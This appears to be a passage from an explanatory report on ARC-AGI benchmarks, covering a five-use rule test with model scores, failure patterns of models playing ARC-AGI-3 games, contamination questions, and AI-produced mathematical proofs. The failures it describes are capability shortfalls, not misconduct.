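| Use | What the model must do | For the example puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Find the largest shape in any grid and recolour it |
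| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair in which a smaller shape turned red |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw some shapes and the correct output |
| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing too much of it | Restore the wrongly coloured shape and recolour the right one |
| Inversion | Find an input that leads to a given output | Give the red shape some other colour |

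The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Programs checked the answers, and a model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five uses.

| Model | Correct output grid | All five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% to 89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% to 89% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |

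Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on output grids but passed as many puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, so the standard score is a poor guide to how well a model can use a rule.

On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, each of the five models passed between 1% and 8%. Classification was especially difficult when a faulty pair came from a person's mistake instead of a software change. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of the human mistakes on the public puzzles and 47% on the new ones. People's wrong answers usually follow a plausible but mistaken rule, such as "leftmost" in the example puzzle, so a model has to know the exact rule to reject them.

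Part of the drop from one use to five occurs because the chances of failure compound. A model with an independent 90% chance of success at each use would succeed at all five 59% of the time.

Much of the rest seems to come from unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 in both. The researchers repeatedly retested it on 20 puzzles it had already passed. Trying each of the five uses once revealed a failure 25.5% of the time, while trying a single use five times revealed one 20.2% of the time. So about four fifths of the failures would have shown up without changing the use. The difference is statistically significant but small.

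The researchers also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program for a puzzle but gave a wrong answer in a separate conversation, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The model also couldn't see its program from the other conversation, so it had to infer the rule again. The result does show that a model that writes down the right rule once may not find or apply it the next time.

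The 1% to 8% is also hard to read as a gap between models and people, because the researchers generally ran the models at low reasoning effort and nobody has measured how often ordinary people succeed at all five uses. For the new puzzles, the researchers confirmed only that at least one colleague could produce the correct output grid.

### Failure patterns in the games

ARC-AGI-3 records every move, so a reader can follow how a model's theory of a game develops. In May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below 1%. Its staff wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't show its reasoning in the official runs, so the staff used a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself.

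They found three common patterns:

- **A model saw what an action did but not what it was for.** In one game, the player has to turn a paint container the right way and then dip it to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move how to turn the container, and by its sixth it had seen how to use the paint. It never put the two together, and it scored 0%.
- **A model mistook the game for a famous one.** GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves on testing that idea. It also scored 0%.
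- **A model finished a level without learning the game.** Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and the model kept clicking on the targets. It scored 2.04%.

The Breakout example shows how knowledge coverage can hurt. The model knew a great deal about games and applied the wrong part of it.

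The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and stick to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right theory but kept considering others and did not act on any of them.

ARC Prize has not published the same analysis for later models, so the evidence about them is indirect. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, so it can have shown very little of any of the three patterns. Later levels count for more, so a model that kept finishing first levels by luck could not come close to that score. Astra's lower score under the standard harness is harder to interpret, but forgetting is a likelier cause than misunderstanding, because Astra solved the same games when it could keep its reasoning. When it could run code, Astra also routinely checked its predictions against the screen, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did not. Models that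 still score below 3% very probably show all three patterns.

High scores on the games could also come from contamination. At the launch, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness hand-built for a known game. According to The Decoder, the model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's result is much better evidence of general skill, because ARC Prize tested it on semi-private games and the adapter contains no strategy for any game. But OpenAI had six months between the benchmark's release and Astra's test, and hasn't disclosed whether it trained the model on similar games.

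### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize described Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization, but repeated its warning from the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Its main reason is that the games are small and closed. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that the designers chose. In most real work, outcomes are partly random, goals are vague, and a person often has to decide which problem is worth solving. Astra could find a hidden goal, but that is a different ability from setting a good one.

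Faisal reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea and not just applying known ones. ARC Prize had also mentioned tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

A test of invention may be difficult to reconcile with ARC's design principle. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Few people can produce a new idea on demand, so such a test may be hard for them too. It will also be harder to score, because a computer can check whether an ARC grid is right but can't easily tell whether an idea is both new and good.

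### Mathematical proofs

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team cited this proof and one by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. The team thinks the proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. It also concluded that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally.

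The proofs are strong evidence against the idea that models only retrieve what they have seen, because no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They still fit the knowledge coverage account, since mathematics has an enormous literature and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. So a model can produce something new in a subject that its training covered well, but the proofs are little evidence of what it can do in subjects that its training covered badly.

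NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports a related objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. After Musk called the proof a sign of superintelligence, LeCun answered that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours, even though companies have billions of hours of driving data. One reader pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Another replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This second reply disputes what counts as prior experience, the same problem that makes ARC scores hard to interpret under Chollet's definition.
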